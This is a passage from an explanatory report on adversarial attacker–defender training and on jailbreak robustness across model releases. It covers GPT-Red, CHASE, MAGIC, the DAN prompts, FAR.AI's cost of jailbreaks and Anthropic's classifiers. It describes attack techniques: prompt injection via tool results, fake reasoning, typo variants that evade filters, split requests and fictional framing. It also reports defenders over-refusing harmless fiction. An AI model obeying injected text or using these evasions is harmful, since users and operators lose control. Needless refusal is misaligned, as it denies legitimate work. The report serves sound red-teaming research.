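A developer who trains an attacker and a defender together can save copies of both during training, then test any saved attacker against any saved defender. OpenAI did this on a small scale while developing GPT-Red, a language model it built to attack its other models. Several academic groups have also trained the two sides together, with much smaller models and often for only a few rounds.

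### How GPT-Red learns

OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it by reinforcement learning, mainly on prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues describe a loop with these steps:

1. The system chooses a defender and gives it an ordinary task, such as finding a document or fixing some code.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, usually a result from one of the defender's tools. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to leak private data.
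3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises it. Only the attack it finally submits counts.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something an outsider couldn't reach. These earn nothing.
5. The system plants the submitted attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
6. The system rewards each side according to the result and updates both models.

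GPT-Red earns its reward if the attack achieves the goal. The defender has to ignore the planted instructions and finish the user's task. If the defender resists the attack but abandons the task, both sides fail, so the contest isn't exactly zero-sum.

For jailbreaks, a different score measures how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful one possible. GPT-Red tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it. The system discards trivial wins, such as a request to translate harmful material already in the prompt.

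The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI's reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published safety training run. Most of the tasks came from OpenAI's ordinary training data, including web browsing, email and coding.

A slower loop runs from one release to the next. OpenAI has trained each new model since GPT-5.2 on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, and GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red itself. GPT-Red trained against past models up to GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues say that its defenders were learning at the same time, but they mention only past models when describing the full run, so it is unclear how much those defenders changed. The evidence on how the two sides adapt comes from smaller runs in which both were learning.

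### Testing GPT-Red for a cycle

In the smaller runs, an attacker tried to make one of OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 models break its developer's instructions. The attack success rate repeatedly dipped and recovered. Wallace and colleagues report that each dip came when the defender learned to stop a strategy, and that the attacker then switched to another.

That curve alone fits a cycle as well as an arms race, but the order in which strategies appeared points to an arms race. Simple attempts to override the developer's instructions came early, and fake reasoning, which imitates the model's own train of thought, came later.

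Stronger evidence comes from a cross-round table, for which Wallace and colleagues tested saved attackers against earlier and later defenders. Later attackers were almost uniformly better against all of them. In a cycle, some later attackers would do worse against older defenders than earlier attackers did. A perfectly uniform ordering would also rule out rings.

But the table compares whole attackers, each of which may have many strategies. A late attacker could beat an old defender by reusing an old strategy. The result therefore shows that the attacker retains old strategies, but it is weaker evidence that the defender retains old protections. The best evidence for the defender is that its average resistance to attacks kept out of its training rose fairly steadily. A defender that kept losing old protections would probably have shown larger drops, though an average can hide a decline against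 one kind of attack.

A strategy that is new to a training run may already be known elsewhere. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that OpenAI's team described fake reasoning as a class of attack they had never seen. But text imitating a model's reasoning was already common in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest, though GPT-Red's version may differ in its details.

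### How well GPT-5.6 held up

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on attacks and tasks that were kept out of its training. In one test, OpenAI trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. Other tests used unfamiliar datasets, or coding work in which the model edits files and runs programs. GPT-5.6 withstood 89% of the attacks in its best test and more than 50% in every test, so close to half may still have worked in the worst case.

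Its results were much better in a repeat of the 2025 injection challenge, with GPT-Red as the attacker. Attacks succeeded less often with each release from GPT-5.3 onwards, and under 4% succeeded against GPT-5.6. That model also withstood every attack that human entrants had written for the challenge, once a person had corrected a grading mistake. It resisted a collection of fake-reasoning attacks 95.9% of the time, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

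The repeated challenge gives one row of a cross-round table, in which the same attacker faces a series of defenders. The attacker's success rate falls along the row and doesn't recover, which is evidence against a cycle. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red had never trained against GPT-5.6. KataGo's retrained versions looked just as secure until they faced new attackers. Unlike the old Go attackers, GPT-Red could try out attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them, but an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might still do much better.

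After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red also got an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut a price, order a new product and cancel another customer's order. On ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

Wallace and colleagues say that robustness is "far from solved". GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks, and people may find kinds of attack that it hasn't found. Grading errors also affect some scores. But the repeated challenge left out the separate safeguards around OpenAI's products, so real attackers should succeed less often than GPT-Red did.

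### When attackers repeat themselves

An attacker in training often finds one method that works and keeps using it until it fails. This matters for cycles because the defender gets practice against only one method at a time. Once the attacker drops a method, the defender can forget how to stop it without immediately getting worse results.

In OpenAI's early experiments, attackers trained with a single defender often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks, especially when the defender didn't learn. They did well mainly against the defender they had trained with.

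Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, measured the collapse in attack variety. In their system, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both sides. As the attacker, it rewrites harmful requests to get past the defender and harmless requests to make the defender refuse them. As the defender, it has to tell the two apart. Another model sorted the attacks into 35 tactics. When only the attacker learned, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

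An attacker that has collapsed into repeating almost the same attack can look very strong if testers choose the wrong target. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained attackers with and without a learning opponent, and with and without a penalty for repetition. They tested each attacker on two outside models, labelled Nemotron and Llama in the table. A diversity score near zero means the attacks were almost identical, and the other figures are the percentage of attacks that worked.

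| How the attacker trained | Diversity | Success on Nemotron | Success on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning opponent and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4 | 6.6 |
| Learning opponent only | 0.514 | 90.9 | 6.0 |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1 | 2.8 |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2 | 0.2 |

Of the four attackers, the one with almost no variety did best against Nemotron, the weaker model, but almost never succeeded against Llama. Testing only on Nemotron would have made that attacker look like the strongest.

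The penalty helped less than a learning opponent did. *PIPETTE* (2026) notes that recent methods discourage repetition by encouraging varied wording. That may not be enough to prevent repetition, because an attacker can reword the same trick indefinitely.

Training against several defenders can also make an attacker's methods more varied. When Tan and colleagues trained attackers against several models instead of one, the attackers became more effective against all three models in the test. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tried each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which suggests GPT-Red had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

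Such attacks could produce a cycle. If one attack works only on defender X and another only on defender Y, a developer who switched between X and Y would make attackers switch too. But GPT-Red can test a defender before choosing an attack, so it doesn't need to abandon either method, and the developer would gain little by switching.

### CHASE: falling harm and a hidden ring

*CHASE* trains an attacker and a defender against each other for three iterations, starting with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model as the defender. The attacker gets no examples of jailbreaks. Its reward multiplies a score for getting past the defender by a score for how well the answer serves the original request, so an attack that fails at either gets no reward.

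The main measure is a harm score from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and any other answer scores higher the more convincing and specific it is. The researchers tested each defender with five attack methods that they hadn't used in training. The average score was 0.479 before training and fell to 0.272, 0.162 and 0.115 over the three iterations.

Over the same period, the trained attacker got past the defender more often, but the average harm score of its own attacks fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then 0.22. The defender's average harm score fell by less in the third iteration than in the second, which the researchers took as a sign that the contest was converging. This is weak evidence, because it covers only two steps and a score already close to zero has little room to fall.

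They also trained a defender on attacks from PAIR, one of the five methods, in which a language model rewrites its prompt after each refusal. Of the other four, TAP searches through many possible rewrites, AutoDAN makes new prompts by recombining old ones, PAP uses persuasion, and the last translates requests into less widely spoken languages. The table compares this defender with the three from CHASE, using harm scores on a standard set of requests called JailbreakBench.

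| Attack | Before training | Trained on PAIR | CHASE 1 | CHASE 2 | CHASE 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.705 | 0.195 | 0.565 | 0.386 | 0.278 |
| TAP | 0.501 | 0.434 | 0.229 | 0.112 | 0.073 |
| AutoDAN | 0.509 | 0.375 | 0.128 | 0.058 | 0.035 |
| PAP | 0.646 | 0.593 | 0.298 | 0.159 | 0.103 |
| Translation | 0.040 | 0.124 | 0.115 | 0.109 | 0.104 |

The PAIR-trained defender and the first CHASE defender (CHASE 1) form a cycle with two attacks, PAP and PAIR. PAP does best against the PAIR-trained defender, scoring 0.593, so a developer choosing between the two defenders would switch to CHASE 1, where PAP scores 0.298. Attackers would then switch to PAIR, which scores 0.565 against CHASE 1. The developer would go back to the PAIR-trained defender, where PAIR scores 0.195, and attackers would return to PAP.

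Further training weakens the ring. CHASE 3 holds every attack to 0.278 or less, so a developer who went back to the PAIR-trained defender would gain at most 0.083 against PAIR and lose 0.490 against PAP. Training on both sets of attacks might remove the ring, but the researchers didn't try this.

One side effect of training the CHASE defenders could help to start a cycle. Harmfulness on translated requests rose slightly after training, from 0.040 to 0.115, and had fallen only to 0.104 by the third iteration. These scores are all low, but they show that gaining protection against some attacks weakened the defenders' protection against another.

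The other drawback, refusing safe requests, is much larger. The first CHASE defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it answered only 44% of 250 safe requests written to look dangerous. It answered 2 of the 25 set in games or fiction. The attacker had relied heavily on fictional framing, and the defender had learned to treat fiction in general as a sign of danger. The researchers suggest that this trade-off may be worthwhile. A company whose customers write novels might disagree and loosen the protection, and fictional framing could then start working as an attack again.

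### What the equilibrium proofs assume

Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium of their game is safe. In the game, an unsafe response earns the defender −1 and a safe one earns between 0 and 1. The attacker tries to minimize the defender's average reward, which makes the game zero-sum. The theorem assumes that the defender can always refuse and earn at least 0. "Safe" here means safe according to the reward model.

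The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender responds unsafely to some prompt at equilibrium. An attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender earns −1 at equilibrium. But the defender could earn at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by switching, which can't happen at an equilibrium.

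This argument treats the defender's response to each prompt as fixed, but language models usually generate text partly at random. Suppose the defender answers an unusual prompt safely and helpfully 60% of the time, earning 1, and unsafely 40% of the time, earning −1, for an average reward of +0.2. If the attacker can keep the defender's average reward at 0 with other prompts, the attacker gains nothing by using this one, and the defender gains nothing by improving its answers to it. The game can then stay at equilibrium even though the defender would still answer this prompt unsafely 40% of the time.

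*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also objects that the theorem guarantees safety only on average. It uses a stricter condition, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If every prompt has a safe response, such a defender always gives one.

Both theorems describe an end point, and Liu and colleagues state that theirs doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Many learning rules circle the equilibrium of a zero-sum game or move away from it. But cycles are less likely in this game because the defender sees the prompt before it responds, so it never has to trade one protection for another. A defender with the best response to every prompt does at least as well as any other, whatever attackers send.

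Real models face that trade-off because they can't always tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Liu and colleagues add a rule that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, and say that the theorem still applies. But their proof depends on a defender that refuses everything, which breaks this rule. The proof would need a defender that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Assuming that such a defender exists means assuming the skill that the training is supposed to teach.

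### Does the contest settle?

Wen and colleagues criticise Self-RedTeam for using one model on both sides, because attack and defence pull the same parameters in opposite directions. MAGIC uses separate models for attack and defence. The attacker first trains on examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request. Then each model trains in turn while the other is frozen.

On one test of disguised harmful requests, MAGIC reduced the attack success rate against a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model from 36.5% to 2.3%. The same safety model supplied the training rewards and judged this test, so the reduction may be overstated. With GPT-4o as the judge, the adaptive attack AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded on 54.7% of requests after MAGIC training, compared with 75% before training and 66.9% after Self-RedTeam training.

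It is less clear that the attacker has to keep learning. On another set of disguised requests, attacks succeeded 19.8% of the time against the full version of MAGIC and only 12.7% against a defender trained with a frozen attacker. But that defender was too cautious. In a separate test, it answered 81% of harmless requests, while the full version answered 94.5%. Self-RedTeam reduced attack success more than training the defender alone, but the defender trained alone faced a fixed set of attacks. A frozen attacker is a harder opponent because it can keep writing new prompts.

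MAGIC also includes a cross-round table, for which Wen and colleagues used 320 harmful requests to test attackers and defenders from different stages against each other. They report that the attacker improved at first and the defender quickly adapted, after which the attacker struggled to find better attacks and play gradually settled.

The attacker may have stopped finding new attacks. Wen and colleagues say that its search depends heavily on the model's ability and on the examples it starts with. Three of the attackers in KataGo's nine-round experiment also seemed stuck, until a later attacker beat the same defenders. A stable table could therefore mean either that the defender is secure or that the attacker is weak.

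Tan and colleagues ran a longer contest, with 16 iterations for the attacker and ten for the defender. A third model judged the responses and was trained alongside the other two. The largest attacker's success rate against an outside model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 22% to 68%. On JailbreakBench, the success rate of attacks on the largest defender fell from 31.5% to 4.6%.

The defenders' scores rose and fell along the way. Each benchmark stayed the same across iterations, so a rise in attack success followed by a fall could mean that a defender had lost some protection and later regained it. Ordinary variation between training runs could also explain this pattern. Tan and colleagues don't say which attacks caused it, and they leave the game's equilibria to future work.

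### Adapting without retraining

Attackers and defenders can also adapt while their models stay the same. In *ACEA*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) built an arena that sends each side hints after every round, based on recent exchanges and a record of what worked in earlier contests. An attacker that follows the hints favours methods that have succeeded and avoids those that keep failing, much as the replicator equation describes.

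This arrangement could make it easy for the models to return to an old strategy. They haven't changed, so they can still use it, and the record may lead them back to it. The arena results don't yet show whether this happens. Shen and colleagues used one attacker, ran each main contest for 30 rounds and cleared the attacker's memory before each new pairing.

Their results do show how misleading a single run can be. In three repeats of the same contest, the attacker succeeded in 20%, 0% and 20% of rounds. If every round had an independent 13% chance of success, the average across the three runs, a run with no successes would happen only about once in 70 runs, so the rounds in a run probably influence one another. Someone who read these three runs as successive rounds of attack and defence might wrongly conclude that a defence had worked briefly and then failed.

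The choice of target model mattered even more. With the same defence in place, the attacker succeeded in 0% of rounds against one target model and 70% against another. In one contest, the target model refused all 30 attacks by itself, so the defence appeared to have a perfect record although it had blocked nothing.

### Training against past opponents

The usual remedy for cycles in games is to keep past strategies and train against them. Policy-space response oracles, a family of training methods, keep past strategies in a payoff table and compute an equilibrium mix of them. They then train a new strategy to beat that mix, add it to the table and repeat. AlphaStar's league used a related idea.

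*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) brought this approach to language models. It builds a population of attackers with different strategies, uses the payoffs between the two sides to approximate a Nash equilibrium, and measures diversity to keep the attackers from all converging on one method. *CoER* (2026) trains attackers and defenders against both current and past opponents, then uses saved attackers to find and repair the defender's remaining weaknesses.

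These methods make a cycle less likely by design, so the lack of a cycle in such a system is weak evidence about what happens when a developer trains mostly on whatever attacks work today. GPT-Red is somewhere in between, because it practises on past defenders, but each new OpenAI model trains on attacks from the latest version of GPT-Red.

### Are the runs long enough?

Neither GPT-Red nor CHASE has produced a published example of an attack that stopped working and later recovered. CHASE may have ended too soon to find one. In the invented cycle with three families of attack, attackers don't return to fictional framing until round 4, so a study with three iterations would miss the return. A cross-round table could reveal the recovery earlier, since fictional framing has already risen from 10% to 40% against Defender 3. The CHASE researchers didn't test their first attacker against their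 third defender.

The number of times each side has had to adapt to the other is a better guide to whether training ran long enough than the number of training steps. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) trains both sides for 120 steps and Self-RedTeam stops after 200, but one step may change a strategy only slightly. GPT-Red's smaller runs went through several rounds of adaptation, and later attackers still did better against old defenders, which is stronger evidence than CHASE's three iterations provide.

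A cycle could also appear late. A model may be able to add its first few protections with little loss elsewhere, and only later have to give one up to add another. CHASE's refusals of harmless fiction suggest that such losses can appear after a single iteration, at least in a small model. GPT-5.6 is far larger and was trained on many tasks at once, so it may be able to add more protections before they appear.

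Another problem is that OpenAI chose the tasks, the goals and the places where GPT-Red could plant text, and built GPT-Red from the same family of models as the defenders. GPT-Red and the defenders could therefore share blind spots, as Tseng and colleagues suspect of Go programs trained by self-play.

The repeat of the 2025 challenge reduces this concern a little, because other people designed the scenarios, but GPT-Red still wrote the attacks. The perfect score against human attacks reassures less, since those attacks were several months old and rarely work on recent models from other companies. Constantin reported in July 2026 that OpenAI has decided not to release GPT-Red, so outside researchers can't run it on models they choose.

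## Safeguards on released models, from one version to the next

Outside the laboratory, each new model or update to a model's filters is a round. Nobody records every attack, so the evidence comes from jailbreaks that people post online, tests by outside researchers, and figures that developers publish about their own products.

### Jailbreaks shared online in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted on Reddit, Discord and other websites between December 2022 and December 2023. They grouped the prompts into 131 families by how much of their text matched. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts, and these lasted 42 days on average from first posting to last. The larger families lasted 208 days on average, and three were still appearing when the collection ended.

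The earliest large family of prompts asked ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", who had no rules to follow. It first appeared in January 2023 and last appeared in October. Prompts in later families were often longer and combined several techniques. First and last dates can't show whether a family disappeared for a while and came back, and people may keep using a prompt after they stop posting it.

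To see how updates affected these prompts, Shen and colleagues ran 55 from the large families and 129 others on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The table gives the percentage of responses that answered a forbidden question.

| GPT-3.5 version | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Others, average | Others, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
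| March 2023 | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 | 64.4 | 100 |
| June 2023 | 41.3 | 67.1 | 99.7 | 61.4 | 100 |
| November 2023 | 41.6 | 10.3 | 47.7 | 16.2 | 86.7 |

The rate without a jailbreak is high because the forbidden topics included legal advice and political lobbying, which the model often helped with anyway.

By November, the model was less likely to answer a question with a jailbreak prompt added than the same question asked directly. It even refused to add 1 and 1 when the sum came with one of the prompts that had stopped working. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. The model doesn't seem to have become better at recognising harmful questions, since it answered them without a jailbreak about as often as before.

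The safeguard was easy to get around. Adding typing errors to 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. As with the circle attack in Go, the altered prompts were new variants, so their success doesn't mean that the old attack had started working again.

Patches alone also don't explain why attackers moved from one family of prompts to the next. The DAN family's last posting came almost a month before the November version, and prompts from the large families still worked about two-thirds of the time on the June version. Users may have met other protections on the ChatGPT website, or just found prompts they liked better.

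### What it costs to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI is a research nonprofit whose chief executive, Adam Gleave, also worked on the KataGo attacks. In June and July 2026, it tested models from four companies on requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers broke known jailbreaks down into 67 parts, such as role-play, false authority and encoded text, and recombined them into 1,500 attacks. A program chose the parts at random for 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose them for the other 500.

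The researchers looked for universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can reuse for many requests. They required an attack to work on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of the five domains. To save money, they tried each attack on eight requests first, then on 24 others, and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half at either stage.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
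|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The average cost is the amount FAR.AI spent running random attacks on a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It covers only the developer's charges for using the model, not the work of building the toolkit. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain on Grok 4.5. But the technical report's definition required the attack to work in only one domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on that model.

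Timm and colleagues also estimate what a careful attacker would spend to find a single universal jailbreak:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

The attacker tests each candidate jailbreak on eight requests and discards it if it works on fewer than half. Those that pass get 103 attempts in total, enough to distinguish fairly reliably between success rates of 75% and 85%.

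Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents and one candidate in ten survives the first test. The average candidate then needs 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, which cost 35 cents. If one candidate in 50 is universal, finding one costs $17.50 on average. The last term raises this figure if the successful candidates are mostly copies of one idea, because a search is less likely to find that idea than to find any one of several.

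This method gives costs of $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where the researchers found no universal jailbreak on either model. An attacker who skipped the first test would pay several times as much. The dollar amounts therefore depend heavily on the assumed attacker, but the models ranked in the same order under every set of assumptions the researchers tried.

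The figure of over $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would work. The bound depends on how many candidates the researchers tried, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also applies only to attackers who search this way, and all 1,500 attacks were static.

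Neither of FAR.AI's searches found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but The Decoder reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, developed one for cyberattacks in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had given them.

FAR.AI also ran the same attacks on earlier models from three of the companies, a rare comparison between versions. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 withstood the attacks, as their successors did, so the result for GPT-5.6 Sol can't show what OpenAI gained by training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

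That could mean protecting one area weakened others, but the developer may simply have worked on biology and neglected the rest. The comparison gives totals for each domain, so it doesn't show whether the same attacks worked on both versions. Even with results for each attack, two versions would be too few to show an attack failing and then working again.

Comparisons of this cost across releases also need to account for changes in the price of using the models. If a developer halved its prices and left its safeguards unchanged, the cost of finding a jailbreak would halve too. Counting attempts instead would avoid this problem.

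### DeepSeek: an old jailbreak that still worked

In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The model refused every harmful request the researchers made directly. They then tried three kinds of jailbreak.

| Attack | Success rate (%) | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 15 minutes |
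| False claim of authority | 99.6 | 45 minutes |
| Planting the start of the model's reply | 99.6 | 150 minutes |

A jailbreak that had circulated on social media worked on DeepSeek's new model without any changes. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on an earlier model, DeepSeek R1, and that all 50 had worked.

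This isn't a cycle, because there is no sign that the old jailbreak ever stopped working. In a cross-round table, the success rates in its row would stay high from one version to the next. To show that an old attack has recovered, a study needs a result from a version on which it failed, as well as its success on a new model.

Struppek and colleagues point out that a developer can't patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded. That doesn't fully explain this result, since they attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have added a filter. But it does give attackers less reason to abandon a jailbreak when a better-defended version comes out, because they can keep using it on the old version they downloaded.

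Attackers can also choose between companies. In September 2026, Scale AI tried 1,849 cyber misuse prompts on six models. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that a downloadable model gave harmful answers to 44% of the prompts, each closed model to under 16%, and the best two to under 1%. If one company improves its safeguards, attackers may move to another company's model and keep the same method.

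### Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has published more about how its safeguards changed. In February 2025, it introduced constitutional classifiers, filters that check what users send to its Claude models and what the models write back. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that Anthropic wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, had Claude generate examples from them, and trained the filters on those examples. When a new kind of attack appears, the company can revise the rules and generate more examples.

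Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

Anthropic then ran a public test of a version that needed less compute, using eight questions about chemical weapons. No entrant got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included codes, role-play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones. An automatic grader told entrants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would find hard to judge. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged throughout, so attackers could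 keep working on the same target.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the replacement for the first version, in which further testing had found two weaknesses. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to disguise its answer. Some of these attacks made the model much less capable, in the worst case lowering its score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 32%.

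The first filters checked questions and answers separately. Anthropic replaced them with a single filter that reads each answer together with the question, which cut successful attacks by more than half but needed 50% more computing. To reduce the computing needed, Anthropic added a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity while the model writes. The detector checks every conversation and passes only suspicious ones on for a fuller check.

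| | First version, 2025 | Second version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused because of the filters (%) | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Extra computing (%) | 23.7 | about 1 |
| Red-teaming | about 3,700 hours (public test) | over 1,700 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 1 | 0 |

The refusal rates come from different models and users, but the improvement is large. This improvement is evidence against the idea that a developer must give up one protection to gain another. Anthropic strengthened its filters against two kinds of attack while making them cheaper and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

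The 1,700 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak don't show that the new filters are stronger, because the 2025 prototype also went more than 3,000 hours without one. A better sign is that 198,000 attempts on the new system turned up only one serious weakness. Trying the winning jailbreak from 2025 on the new filters would directly test whether old protections lasted, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't include such a result.

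Disguised language remains a concern, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the new system, suggests training the models themselves to resist it. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems". When a search finds no universal jailbreak, the search method may simply have been too weak.

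### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two systems released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, the experts took 10 minutes to jailbreak the first system, using a publicly known weakness. The second took them more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

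The institute doesn't name the systems or say that they came from the same developer, so the difference may be between two companies rather than two versions. Each figure comes from one test, and luck affects how long a search takes. If both systems were equally hard to break, with the same chance of success in every minute, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 5% of the time. The need for a new jailbreak makes luck a less likely explanation. The testers had probably become more skilled over the six months, which would make the increase more impressive.

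Progress was much slower in other areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the institute's figures as five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Downloadable models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

These figures could miss a shift like the one in the A/B example, where attackers move to whatever the defender has neglected. But attackers don't move freely between these areas, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon can't settle for malware. A developer who neglects one area leaves it weak but doesn't necessarily start a cycle.

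### Better models or better filters?

A released system may become harder to break because the model improved or because the company put stronger protections, such as filters, around it. For its 2025 figures, Anthropic attacked the same version of Claude with and without filters, using 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% with them, so the filters provided most of the protection against these attacks.

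Tests of finished products can't show whether a refusal came from the model or a filter. This limit applies to FAR.AI's tests, which sent attacks through each company's ordinary developer API. The UK institute attributes much of the progress it saw to safety training and to added layers, including monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks. Like Dziemian and colleagues, it found that a model's general ability was a poor guide to its robustness.

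A more capable model can make an old filter less effective. The UK AI Security Institute warns that an attacker might talk to a capable model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. An attack that failed because the previous version couldn't follow the code could then work on the new one, even though the company had removed no protection.

Account bans make an attack slower and more expensive without changing its success rate per attempt. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds in 1% of attempts and the company closes an account after 20 failures. The attacker then has about an 18% chance of success with each account and would need five or six accounts on average. Anthropic says that in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly set off its filters, but it didn't do this in the public test. FAR.AI's dollar figures don't include the cost of replacing closed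 accounts either.

Companies can change filters and monitoring at any time, so a model's name doesn't fully identify the defender, and a test result may not apply to the same model a week later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. After the UK institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times. According to The Decoder, the institute couldn't check how well the final version worked because the deployed system had a configuration problem.

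### Few old attacks on new models

Little of this evidence shows how well one fixed attack worked on several successive versions. Shen and colleagues' table covers three versions of GPT-3.5, and FAR.AI's comparisons cover two versions from each of three companies. The UK institute's experts look for any attack that works on the system they are testing. This is the right way to measure current risk, but it doesn't show whether an old protection has lapsed.

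Some organisations run known attacks repeatedly. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, has a test that applies widely known jailbreaks and measures how far a system's safety score falls. The security company F5 (2026) publishes a regular index of model security, and its August edition ranked Claude Fable 5 highest and Grok 4.5 lowest, as FAR.AI did. Beijing-AISI's *Jailbreak Attack Results Leaderboard* compares models under different attacks.

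An overall score can improve even if one old jailbreak starts working again, though, as long as two others stop working. Showing that an attack worked, stopped working and then worked again requires comparable results for each attack on at least three dated versions. Companies and testers have good reason to keep the text of working attacks private, but they could publish these results under code names.

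## How to design tests that will be repeated

Comparable results across several versions are hard to collect, partly because each test affects how later models are trained. A developer who learns which attacks worked can train against them before the next test. The score may then improve while the model stays almost as easy to break. Repeated testing is therefore a game of its own between an evaluator who looks for failures and a developer who trains on the failures found in the last test.

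### A game on a circle

*The Evaluation Game* (Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) models this contest on a circle with a circumference of 1. Each point is a possible attack, and neighbouring points are similar attacks. The evaluator has *m* evenly spaced attacks and sends one per round, in order. The developer trains on every attack it receives, and each fix protects all points within a certain distance, called its reach. In each round, the developer can also train on one variation of an attack it has already seen, made by moving that attack round the circle by a multiple of 1/*n*.

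A variation helps only if it lands close enough to an attack that is still to come. Unless it lands exactly on that attack, it misses by at least

gcd(*m*, *n*) / (*m* × *n*)

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. If the reach is no greater than this threshold, and *m* and *n* have no common factor, variations are useless. The evaluator then finds a failure in each of its first *m* rounds, and stops only because it has run out of attacks.

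With five attacks and moves of a third of the circle, the threshold is 1/15, or about 0.067. The table shows the results above and below this threshold if the developer chooses its variations well.

| Round | Position of attack | Reach of 0.06 | Reach of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
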